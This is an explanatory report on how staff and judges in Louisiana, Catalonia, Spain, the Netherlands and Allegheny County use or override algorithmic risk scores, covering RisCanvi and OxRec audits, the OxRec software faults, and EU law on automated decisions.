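The parole committee decides whether someone is ready for supervised release only if that person gets a hearing, although *Parole In Louisiana* (2026), the Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' guide for prisoners, still says that "the Committee alone decides." People who don't get a hearing can apply to have their sentences shortened, which takes four favorable votes from the Board of Pardons and the governor's approval. The board expects more such applications. Its goals for the 2026 legislative session did not include changing the low-risk rule.

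Many of the people the rule excludes will still leave prison before their full terms end, because other laws require their release once they have earned enough credit for good behavior. In 2025 the board began reviewing these people's risk and needs before release to decide which conditions of supervision might help them. Board members may now study the file of someone who was denied a hearing because of their score, but they cannot use what they find to change the release date.

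## Catalonia: prison staff who rarely depart from the score

In Catalonia, the Spanish region around Barcelona, prison staff may change the result of their risk tool, RisCanvi, and judges may disregard it, whereas Louisiana's law stops the parole board from acting against a high score. Yet in 2021 a Catalan official estimated that prison staff accepted RisCanvi's result at least 95 percent of the time. Staff may defer to the scores, agree with them, or have already shaped them through the answers they enter.

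### From interview to judge

Academics and prison workers developed RisCanvi for the Catalan government, which has used it since 2009. It rates five risks: reoffending in general, violent reoffending, violence inside prison, self-harm, and breaking the terms of a sentence or temporary release. A short version with 10 questions rates risk as low or high. If it shows a high risk or the person committed a violent crime, staff use the full version, which has 43 factors and adds a medium rating.

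AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators interview the prisoner and enter the answers. About 750 people used the tool daily in 2021, including around 100 validators, who decide whether the software's risk level fits the information entered.

Staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* found longer gaps for most prisoners. Complete records were reliably available only near the end of a sentence, when Catalan law requires an assessment. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, though the study counted only full assessments (Ara, 2025, *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent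 incidents*). Catalan prisons held 9,583 people in September 2026 (Castaño, 2026, *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%*), so assessing everyone every six months would take about 19,000 assessments a year.

When a prisoner applies for parole, the judge typically receives a report on the person's conduct in prison that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to Desmarais in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist in Barcelona, calls the tool "the centerpiece of the process that leads to a petition of parole." RisCanvi also informs decisions about temporary release and how restrictive a person's imprisonment should be, so a rating can affect someone's freedom long before a parole hearing. Spanish law ties these decisions to progress in treatment rather than time served, according to Alemán Aróstegui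 (2023) in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*.

Human sign-off also makes the score harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker.

### Where the 95 percent figure comes from

Jordi Camps, then head of the Catalan prisons' rehabilitation service, told AlgorithmWatch that the algorithm's result matches the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more." He did not say how many cases he meant, from which years, or whether anyone had counted them. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a 2024 audit, likewise reports changes in "less than 5% of cases" without giving a total. The two figures may have the same origin, so the second does not clearly confirm the first.

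The missing denominator matters because a full assessment produces five ratings. Suppose staff fully assess 1,000 prisoners and change 250 of the 5,000 ratings. They have overridden 5 percent of ratings, but if each change concerns a different prisoner, they have overridden part of the assessment for 25 percent of prisoners. Camps's figure also covers only the validators' view of the risk level, and nobody has published how often Catalan judges decide against it.

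### Deference, agreement or adjusted answers

Automation bias is one possible explanation. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi works mostly automatically, and that the professionals who use it often don't fully understand it and have little influence over its results. A validator who does not know how the software weighs the answers has little basis for rejecting its rating.

Staff may also agree with the tool. Castillo told El País (2021) that people who see the same 43 items predict about as well as the algorithm, which had an AUC of about 0.7. But similar accuracy does not explain 95 percent agreement, because two equally accurate forecasters can err about different people.

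Some agreement would arise by chance, because the tool rarely predicts reoffending. Its published error rates imply that it flagged about 8 percent of the people released in 2019. If staff had also flagged 8 percent, but at random, the two would still have agreed about 85 percent of the time. Agreement of 95 percent is only about 10 points above that level, whether it comes from deference or from shared judgment.

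The third explanation is that staff change the answers until they get the rating they want. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, held focus groups that included six people who worked with the Catalan Justice Department. Professionals said they sometimes "compensate" for a higher value on one item with a lower value on another, so that the final score fits their own view of the person. This is evidence that the practice exists, but six people are too few to show how common it is.

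Suppose a psychologist answers "yes" to a question about poor response to treatment, and the software rates the prisoner high-risk. The psychologist thinks medium is fairer, changes the answer to "maybe," and gets a medium rating, which the validator accepts. The file records no override, although the psychologist has in effect overridden the first rating. The psychologist may be right about the prisoner, but has not recorded why. The changed answer also stays in the records that researchers later use to test the tool. One participant said that some colleagues take a more punitive approach to the answers and others a more rehabilitative one, so a prisoner's score may depend partly on who fills in the form.

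Staff who want to help a prisoner may have good reason not to override a score openly. *Model Multiplicity* cites reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose parole. If the psychologist changes an answer instead, there may be no high score for prosecutors to use.

### What professionals did when they saw a prediction

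Portela and colleagues also ran an experiment with 541 members of the public and 68 people with relevant training, including professionals from the Justice Department. Participants read 11 cases blended from real records and estimated the chance that each person described would return to prison for a violent crime within two years. Most participants then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their estimates. This version had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the original.

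Members of the public revised their estimates in 26 percent of cases, data scientists in 13 percent, and people with a background in criminology, social work or prisons in 37 percent. In the focus groups, data scientists said they moved their estimates about halfway toward the tool's when the two differed. The prison and criminology experts sometimes did the same, but said they kept their own estimate when they felt confident. As participants worked through the cases, their initial estimates also tended to move closer to the tool's.

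Across all trained participants, the average AUC rose from 0.64 before they saw the prediction to 0.71 afterward. It is less clear that people did better with the tool than they would have without it. In one round, members of the public who saw predictions as percentages improved from 0.58 to 0.67, but 17 people who never saw a prediction scored 0.65. Few of the differences between people with and without the tool were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some participants put less effort into their first guess because they expected help. The researchers also used only 11 cases, choosing three reoffenders and eight others. That makes 24 pairs to rank, so a rise of 0.07 means one or two more pairs in the right order.

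The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the 95 percent reflects agreement alone. The experts revised their estimates in more than a third of cases, so they must have disagreed with the tool at first in those cases. Castillo Ocaranza also writes that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than human experts. If so, staff working independently should often give a higher rating. But a move from 35 to 30 percent counted as a revision in the experiment, and such a small change might not alter a prison rating of low, medium or high. Staff in a real prison have also usually met the person they are rating.

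The Justice Department could distinguish between the three explanations by having staff rate some prisoners without seeing the score and by logging every answer staff change after the score appears.

| Explanation | Ratings made without the score | Answers changed after the score appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Often differ from the score | Few |
| Real agreement | Usually match the score | Few |
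| Adjusted answers | Often differ from the score | Many, especially near a cut-off |

Experienced staff may know which answers lead to a high rating and adjust their answers before running the software. A second team could check for this by filling in the questionnaire from the same file and comparing answers. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs Eticas, told Desmarais there is no data on how people handle the algorithm's suggestions.

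### Two audits of the tool

Eticas, working with the human rights group Irídia, audited RisCanvi without relying on its owner's cooperation. Eticas calls this the first adversarial audit of a criminal justice algorithm in Europe. The auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. They concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair enough, and that it linked some factors to risk in arbitrary ways. Prisoners often did not know their risk rating or even that the system existed.

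The audit criticized RisCanvi both for letting outcomes depend too much on discretion and for involving too little human intervention. Both criticisms could be true if staff use their discretion when they answer the questions and then rarely change the resulting rating.

Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, replied that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. The Justice Department did not respond to Desmarais. In 2025 it told Ara that an external audit it commissioned had found "a robust predictive capacity," comparable to that of similar tools abroad. The department put the tool's success rate at 75 to 80 percent and said it was preparing an update.

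That audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), was finished before Eticas published its own. Dribia had access to the department's internal records, though it also tested predictions of reoffending on people released in 2015. It found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the short version made more errors in predicting reoffending by foreigners. The full version's AUC was 0.65 for general reoffending and 0.68 for violent reoffending. It reached 0.75 only for self-harm and violence in prison, so the department's success rate, which the department did not define, probably does not measure how well the tool predicts crime after release.

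Dribia also found that 81 percent of the people who later reoffended had not received a high-risk rating from RisCanvi, while 6 percent of those who did not reoffend had. Andrés Pueyo said that officials can move the cut-offs to release more or fewer people, so a validator who accepts a "low" rating also accepts the officials' choice about which mistakes to tolerate.

No company owns RisCanvi, but Dribia found that the software had no documentation, so any question about the code or change to it had to go through one particular consultant at an external supplier. Dribia recommended that the government publish the code and report on accuracy and bias at least twice a year.

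### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a validator who understands RisCanvi perfectly sees only one of many possible scores. In *Model Multiplicity*, Ashwin Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models that weighted the risk factors differently but were about equally accurate on the data used to build them. Two models picked at random gave the same classification for 91 percent of people released in 2019, and all 78 gave the same classification for about 70 percent. For the other 30 percent, the choice of model determined whether they counted as likely reoffenders. Most of these people were close to the cut-off.

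Castillo (2026) summed up the study's advice in a November post: "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk." Under this rule, each prisoner gets the lowest score that any of the models produces. The researchers argue that a prisoner should not be worse off because of an arbitrary choice between models, particularly since prisoners cannot see the formula and so can hardly contest it. They compare the rule to the legal principle that doubt favors the accused.

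The table below applies the study's error rates to 1,000 people, 290 of whom will return to prison within five years, the same share as among people released in 2019.

| Method | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 37 | 244 |
| A single new model, on average | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 197 | 90 |

The rule is more lenient than using one of the new models. Compared with RisCanvi now, it would miss far fewer reoffenders but wrongly flag about five times as many people. Adopting it would therefore mean deciding again how to balance the two kinds of mistake, and prisoners as a group might not benefit. The researchers have also not tested how staff would use the new scores.

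The study's most useful finding for the person who signs is that the models' disagreement is concentrated in particular cases. A validator who sees "high" cannot tell whether all the models would have given the same rating or half would have given the opposite one. If the software showed this, staff could focus on the doubtful cases, and a judge would know when a rating was uncertain. At present, even if staff overrode 5 percent of the ratings for general reoffending, all in doubtful cases, they would reach at most a sixth of the people the models disagree about.

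### The older table in other Spanish prisons

Most other Spanish prisons use a much simpler tool to decide on temporary release. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* describes a table of ten factors, including drug dependency, earlier offenses and the distance between the prison and the place of release. The table dates from 1993, after a triple murder involving a prisoner who had absconded on leave had alarmed the public, and its formula has not changed since. It gives the maximum risk to anyone from outside the European Union who has no ties to Spain, even if every other factor is as favorable as possible. Only 83 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the original study were in that position.

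A panel of prison staff makes a recommendation on each application and must give special reasons if it contradicts the table. Ana Gordaliza, a prison educator who takes part in these meetings, said that staff often use the table to give "a slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. If they think a foreign prisoner is ready for release, they leave the table out and write a more detailed report. Counting only the panel's formal contradictions of the score would therefore miss some of its disagreement, as with the adjusted answers in Catalonia.

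Fanega (2024) notes that the prison system must disclose what determined a decision if the prisoner or their lawyer asks. But one prisoner told Civio that a refusal he received listed several reasons, such as his long sentence, and gave the table's result only as initials and a number, without explaining them.

Courts can also give the score more weight than prison staff did. Civio found 250 published rulings from 2024 in which provincial courts, which hear appeals over temporary release, cited the table. In 206 of them the court based its decision on the table's result, and in at least 37 of those it went against the panel's recommendation. Staff can therefore depart from a score and give their reasons, and a judge can still decide the case on the score. The count covers only published appeals, so it does not show how often this happens overall.

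## The Netherlands: a faulty calculation unnoticed from 2018 to 2025

Dutch probation officers departed from their risk tool, OxRec, in about 22 percent of cases, far more often than Catalan prison staff reportedly changed RisCanvi's ratings. They had to give reasons for each departure, and a judge made the final decision. Yet for seven years neither the officers nor the judges noticed that the software was calculating the scores wrongly. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security found the faults in 2025, when it examined the program's code.

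### From thirteen answers to a judge

Three organizations provide probation services in the Netherlands, one of them run by the Salvation Army. When a prosecutor asks for advice on a suspect, a probation officer interviews the person and people who know them and collects judicial records. The officer then assesses nine areas of life, such as housing, money and addiction, before using OxRec. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectorate's report, officers used OxRec a little over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

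The tool has 13 inputs. Six are the person's sex, age, marital status, education, employment and income, and another is a score for their neighborhood. The rest are the length of detention, whether the current offense was violent, whether the person has a previous conviction for violence, and whether they have alcohol, drug or mental health problems. OxRec uses these inputs to calculate the chance of any new offense, and of a violent one, within one and two years.

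The two-year figures determine the risk bands. For reoffending in general, a chance below 30 percent is low, 30 to 49 percent is medium, and 50 percent or more is high. For violent reoffending, the medium band starts at 10 percent and the high band at 30.

The officer then recommends measures that might reduce the risk, such as treatment or an alcohol ban. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the government's public Algorithm Register, the report goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge, with the OxRec results in an appendix. The advice can influence the sentence the prosecutor asks for and the judge's decision on prison or early release. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

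### The faults

OxRec uses one formula for people who have been detained and another for people who have not. The probation service's software had swapped them. As a result, scores were too low for detained people and too high for everyone else.

The software also treated people detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. Because of the swap, this mistake happened to assign them the right formula. Correcting only the swap would therefore have made their scores wrong.

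A third fault affected people with drug problems. In the formula for general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse should have been 0.571, but the software used 0.512. In this kind of model, a weight *w* multiplies the expected rate of reoffending by *e^w*, where *e* is about 2.718. The correct weight multiplies the rate by about 1.77 and the wrong one by about 1.67, so the software understated the rate for these people by about 6 percent.

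OxRec's original version had two more inputs, severe mental illness and migration background. The Dutch version treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with conditions such as psychosis get scores that are too low. The service removed migration background to avoid discrimination, but gave everyone 30.75 percent of its weight, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners whose data was used to develop the original formula had a migration background. That can give a reasonable average for a large group, but it doesn't fit any individual, since each person either has a migration background or does not. The Inspectorate says the developers should have recalculated all the other weights after removing an input.

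The weights came from 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch service also scores unconvicted suspects. Before adopting OxRec in 2018, the service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The forecasts were much too high, so the developers lowered them all by the same factor. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently. For example, employment meant paid work in Sweden, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children.

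### How often the band was wrong

An error changed a person's band only if it moved the score across a limit. The software's underestimates of general reoffending averaged 4.9 percentage points in the Inspectorate's simulation. If a score is 5 points too low, someone whose risk should be 42 percent gets 37 and is still rated medium, but someone who should get 52 percent gets 47 and is rated medium instead of high.

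To estimate how often this happened, the inspectors listed all possible combinations of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
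| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The band for general reoffending was therefore wrong for about 21 percent of the possible combinations of answers. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says that the risk was wrong "in approximately a quarter of the recommendations." That rounds 21 percent up to a quarter and treats possible combinations as actual recommendations.

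The simulation gives each combination equal weight, however rare it is in practice, so severe mental illness must be far more common in the simulation than among real clients. The balance between underestimates and overestimates could also differ in reality. The swap made scores too high for people who had not been detained, so if they made up most of the caseload, the software may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it.

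The simulation also compared the Dutch scores with a version of OxRec that counts migration background. Some of the 21 percent therefore comes from the decision to leave that factor out to avoid discrimination, and correcting the software alone would not remove that part. The Inspectorate did not recalculate the scores of actual clients, and it did not study how the errors affected officers' advice or judges' sentences.

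### What probation officers saw and heard

The Inspectorate saw several signs that OxRec did more than support officers. According to the training material, the tool was meant to supplement their judgment, and they could depart from its result if they gave reasons.

The software filled in the percentages and the band automatically, then immediately asked for the officer's final judgment. The inspectors warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Officers could not see the weights, even though the developers had published them, so they could not tell which answers had contributed most to a "high" rating. The service also didn't explain the tool well enough for officers to know when its results were less reliable.

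An internal training podcast told officers that their own judgment was about as reliable as a coin toss and that they should not simply set OxRec aside. If OxRec rated the risk "low" but the officer thought it was "medium," the podcast said the officer could check whether the percentage was only one or two points below the medium band and adjust their judgment accordingly. This advice treats a difference of one or two points as meaningful, although the software was typically wrong by about five.

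The coin-toss comparison was also too favorable to the tool. Even the developers' version predicted only modestly well, with an AUC of 0.68. Nobody had tested the accuracy of the version officers used, which had the formulas swapped.

The inspectors interviewed five probation officers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it saved them some thinking and explaining, and that it could settle a doubtful case. Others said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had earlier found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced officers' final judgments the most, although they did not consider the score decisive.

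Officers' judgments matched OxRec's result in 78 percent of cases. As in Catalonia, that could reflect deference or agreement, because officers saw the score before giving their final judgment. Showing officers the weights might not have led to more overrides. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses, officers use three other tools that show the points for each answer, and their judgments matched those results in 82 percent of cases. However, those officers have special training, and the tools may suit their cases better.

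### Why nobody noticed

If the simulation matched the real caseload, about 9,200 of the 43,500 general risk bands each year were wrong. Officers overrode the tool 22 percent of the time, or about 9,600 times a year, which in principle was enough to correct every wrong band. But if the overrides were unrelated to the faults, they would have changed only about 2,000 of the wrong bands, some of them in the wrong direction.

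An officer who reviews one case at a time can notice that a score does not fit the person, but will find it much harder to notice that the software makes the same mistake with everyone in a group. Suppose it gives a detained man a 35 percent risk when the right figure is 40. His file doesn't show the error, because all his answers are correct. Whether he reoffends doesn't show it either, because both outcomes are consistent with a 35 percent risk. Comparing him with other detained people won't help, because their scores are also too low.

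Even an officer who assessed 60 such people and counted how many reoffended could not tell a rate of 35 percent from one of 40 percent. The expected counts are 21 and 24, and chance alone often moves a count like this by about 4. Among 4,000 people, the expected counts are 1,400 and 1,600, and chance typically moves the count by only about 30. An agency that compared its scores with later offenses would notice that gap, but the probation service had not validated OxRec again since adopting it.

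Officers often don't find out whether their clients reoffend. The service saw OxRec as a partial remedy, because the score would give officers feedback on their judgment. But because the software was faulty, officers could have learned its mistakes. An officer who rightly considered detained people high-risk would repeatedly see "medium" and might start to judge them more leniently. Participants in the Catalan experiment similarly moved their first estimates toward the tool's during the experiment. If this happened in the Netherlands, some of the error could persist in officers' judgment after the service fixes the tool.

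Judges were even less able to notice the fault. They received the percentage, the band and an officer's explanation, which would usually have matched the score. The officer's signature therefore looked like a second opinion, although the officer had seen the score before forming a final view.

A software test would have been much simpler than comparing scores with later offenses. Someone could have entered the answers for one imaginary prisoner and checked the tool's score against one calculated by hand from the published formula. California's corrections department and the university that developed its risk tool do something similar before each software update. The Inspectorate found that the Dutch service did not have enough tests to catch the faults.

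The service could also have studied the overrides as a group. If officers had sensed the problem, they would have tended to raise the assessed risk for detained people and lower it for everyone else. That pattern would have been a reason to check the formulas, though not proof that they were swapped.

### Call workers in Allegheny County

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also faced a software fault, and they overrode many of the wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's hotline, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children were to be removed from their home or reported again. If a child's risk of removal scored 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval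 not to investigate.

For some time, a fault caused the tool to read certain facts in the county's records as zero. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were clearly wrong. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarizes the study, notes that call workers drew on experience and outside information to open investigations despite low scores.

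The type of fault probably explains much of the workers' success. If the tool counted a father's three jail terms as none and gave the family a low score, the score would look odd to a worker who could see the jail terms in the county's records and had just heard the caller describe the home. In the Netherlands, the formula was wrong but the answers entered into it were correct, so there was no fact in the file that the score had left out and an officer could find. Allegheny's fault also left many scores intact, so workers had a sense of what a normal score was for a similar family.

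The kind of prediction may matter too. An officer must estimate how likely a person is to reoffend over two years, and no fact in the file can settle that. A call worker also estimates future harm, but a caller may describe something urgent enough to justify an investigation regardless of the score.

The direction of an error can also affect whether people catch it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. For violent offenses, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. If Dutch officers and judges reacted similarly, they would have been more likely to correct scores that were too high than those that were too low.

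Nobody has made the same comparison in the Netherlands, so it is not known whether Dutch officers did worse than Allegheny's workers in individual cases. Officers may have overridden many of the wrong scores without realizing that the errors had a common cause. The overrides in Allegheny did not fix the software either. The county had used the tool for some time before the glitch was discovered, and until then each family depended on its own call worker to notice a bad score.

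### Who made the mistakes?

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times that the flawed predictions came from errors in the local software and that the original developers "were not involved in this" (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026). His defence is sound for the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight, because the developers had published the right formula and the probation service had installed a different one.

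It is a weaker answer to the missing inputs. The developers dropped severe mental illness during their own Dutch validation because the Dutch data did not record it. They also supplied the 30.75 percent figure. Fazel argues that leaving out severe mental illness has a minimal effect because no more than 3 percent of comparable people have such a condition. That is a reasonable point about the average score, but a person with psychosis still gets a score that is too low.

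Fazel also disputes that OxRec "relies on" old Swedish data, because the developers revised it for the Netherlands. The Inspectorate agrees that they lowered the forecasts to match Dutch reoffending rates, but notes that the weights still come from the Swedish data. The adjustment could correct the average forecast, but it doesn't show whether unemployment, for example, predicts reoffending as well among Dutch suspects as among Swedish prisoners.

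The two sides disagree most about the size of the errors. Fazel's team simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference of about 1 percent, so Fazel said the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. The statement does not specify which kind of reoffending this refers to. For violent reoffending, the Inspectorate's figures also imply an average error of about 1 point. For general reoffending, they imply about 5 points, or about 2 if overestimates cancel out underestimates. The two simulations probably also used different mixes of people. Even if the average error was small, someone whose score was close to a limit could have been placed on the wrong side of it.

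The probation service chose to adopt the tool and was responsible for checking the software, but none of its staff clearly had that job. The Inspectorate found that no single person or body was in charge of the algorithms and that knowledge about them was scattered across the three organizations. The formula was public rather than a vendor secret, but outsiders who studied it could not see that the service had installed it wrongly. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, published a critique of OxRec in 2020, warning that the neighborhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The service took no steps to measure or prevent such discrimination.

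### The pause

The Inspectorate told the heads of the three organizations about its first findings in July 2025. The service repaired the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the findings became public. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 more times between July and February, many of them after the repair but before the service had fully checked the software.

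A member of parliament, Struijs, asked why the service had not stopped using OxRec sooner. State secretary Van Bruggen replied in *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) that a pause affected the daily work of many officers and needed careful preparation. The service had told the inspectors that a shutdown would have very damaging operational consequences. These statements are hard to reconcile with the service's claim that OxRec is only a "mirror" in which officers check a judgment they have already reached. Officers who used it only that way should have been able to manage without it fairly quickly.

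The service maintains that the tool does not determine the advice and makes it more efficient and consistent, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The service accepted all the Inspectorate's recommendations and plans to use OxRec again once it has made the improvements, which include a full check of the software and an investigation into whether the neighborhood and income inputs discriminate. In the meantime, officers assess risk without the tool and have colleagues review their work, which may catch careless judgments but is less likely to reveal a bias that the whole office shares.

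The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody could establish afterward whether they had changed any advice, let alone any sentence, because the advice always rests on human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct. It was thus citing the safeguard against wrong scores as its reason for not tracing the harm. When another member of parliament, Coenradie, asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a harsher sentence because of the algorithms, Van Bruggen answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) and referred to the same letter. If nobody can trace the effect of a wrong score, the lack of known victims is not evidence that nobody was harmed.

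The ministry is probably right that nobody can now know how an officer in 2021 would have judged a case with a different score. But the service should be able to recalculate many of the old scores, since the Inspectorate suggests that it could have used the data collected since 2018 to retrain the tool. It could then notify people whose risk band had been wrong, starting with those still in prison or under supervision, and let them ask for a review. None of the Inspectorate's five recommendations calls for this. Comparing the corrected scores with officers' judgments would also show whether officers had overridden wrong scores more often than right ones, as the call workers in Allegheny did.

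The Algorithm Register's entry for OxRec, last changed four days after the pause, lists the tool as "in development" and states that researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. It also states that there is "always meaningful human intervention" when officers use the tool, a point on which the Inspectorate had raised concerns. The ministry promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. In early December it was still unclear whether officers had started using OxRec again.

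## European law on when a human decision counts as human

According to the Dutch register, officers always intervene meaningfully when they use OxRec. If that is true, an officer's risk assessment is not an automated decision under European data protection law, and a ban in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) does not apply to the tool. If officers merely pass on the score, the service could be breaking both laws. American courts ask a similar question when they consider whether a score determined a sentence, but in Europe, whether an agency may use a tool at all can depend on the answer.

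### Two laws on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most use of personal data in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that legislation authorizes with suitable safeguards.

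Police forces, prosecutors and prisons mostly come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. It covers the use of personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes and to carry out criminal penalties. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless legislation authorizes the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. It has no exception for consent, so a prison could not rely on a prisoner's agreement. The article also bans profiling that uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, and results in discrimination.

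A prison that scores someone to decide on temporary release is carrying out a penalty, so the Directive would normally apply. It is less clear whether it applies to a probation organization that advises a court about a suspect. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate judged the probation service by the GDPR and found a breach, because the service had never carried out the required data protection impact assessment for OxRec. It had assessed its advisory work as a whole, but without mentioning the algorithms.

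### The SCHUFA ruling

Both laws depend on the word "solely," which seems to exempt any decision that a human makes. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

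Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover SCHUFA's automated calculation of a probability score. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases." The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in lending.

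On this reasoning, a loan officer's signature does not help SCHUFA, because the officer had no part in calculating the score. The officer's actions matter only as evidence of how much influence the score has.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in people's right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give that information, and the bank could not give it because it did not know the formula. Glenn Rodríguez was in much the same position in New York, where the parole board did not know how COMPAS had weighed the answer he disputed.

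### Would a probation score count?

The SCHUFA ruling concerns credit and the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Directive uses nearly the same words, so a court could well extend the reasoning to reoffending scores. It is harder to tell whether such a score plays a determining role. The outcome in SCHUFA rested on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

An overall agreement rate cannot establish that fact. Suppose a tool rates 80 of 1,000 prisoners high-risk. Staff accept all 920 of the other ratings but reject 50 of the 80 high ones. They agree with the tool 95 percent of the time but accept only 30 of the 80 high ratings, or 38 percent. Neither Catalonia's 95 percent nor the 78 percent for OxRec measures how often a bad score leads to a bad outcome, which is the relevant figure.

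OxRec's influence looks weaker than SCHUFA's on the available evidence. Officers depart from it in more than a fifth of cases, and a judge then decides with other information. But researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec was the most important factor in officers' final judgments about violent reoffending. If judges usually followed the officers, a defendant would have a stronger argument. Louisiana's rule would easily meet the test if European law applied there, because a moderate rating bars parole however good the prisoner's record is.

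The argument about a gap in protection is also weaker for most prison and probation scores. An agency that runs a published formula can explain the result, whereas a bank could not explain a SCHUFA score. The Court also relied partly on the GDPR's express right to information about the logic of an automated decision, which the Directive lacks. The closest parallel to SCHUFA would be an agency that relies on a vendor's secret formula.

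A person who won on this ground might still not stop an agency from using the score, because a legislature could authorize it. The person might then gain only a right to human intervention, which the agency already claimed to provide. But the Court held that a law authorizing such decisions under the GDPR must also require sound statistical methods and measures to minimize errors and correct inaccurate data. Those requirements could have helped people whose scores came from OxRec's faulty software more than another human review.

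### How OxRec escapes the ban

The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, whether or not anyone challenges a decision. Article 5 bans AI that uses only profiling or personality traits to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behavior. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the ban to the principle that authorities should judge people on what they have done rather than what a system predicts.

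The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Under the European Commission's guidelines, other factors an agency considers besides the profile take a tool outside the ban only if they are "real, substantial, and meaningful," according to the Future of Privacy Forum. National authorities can fine violators up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

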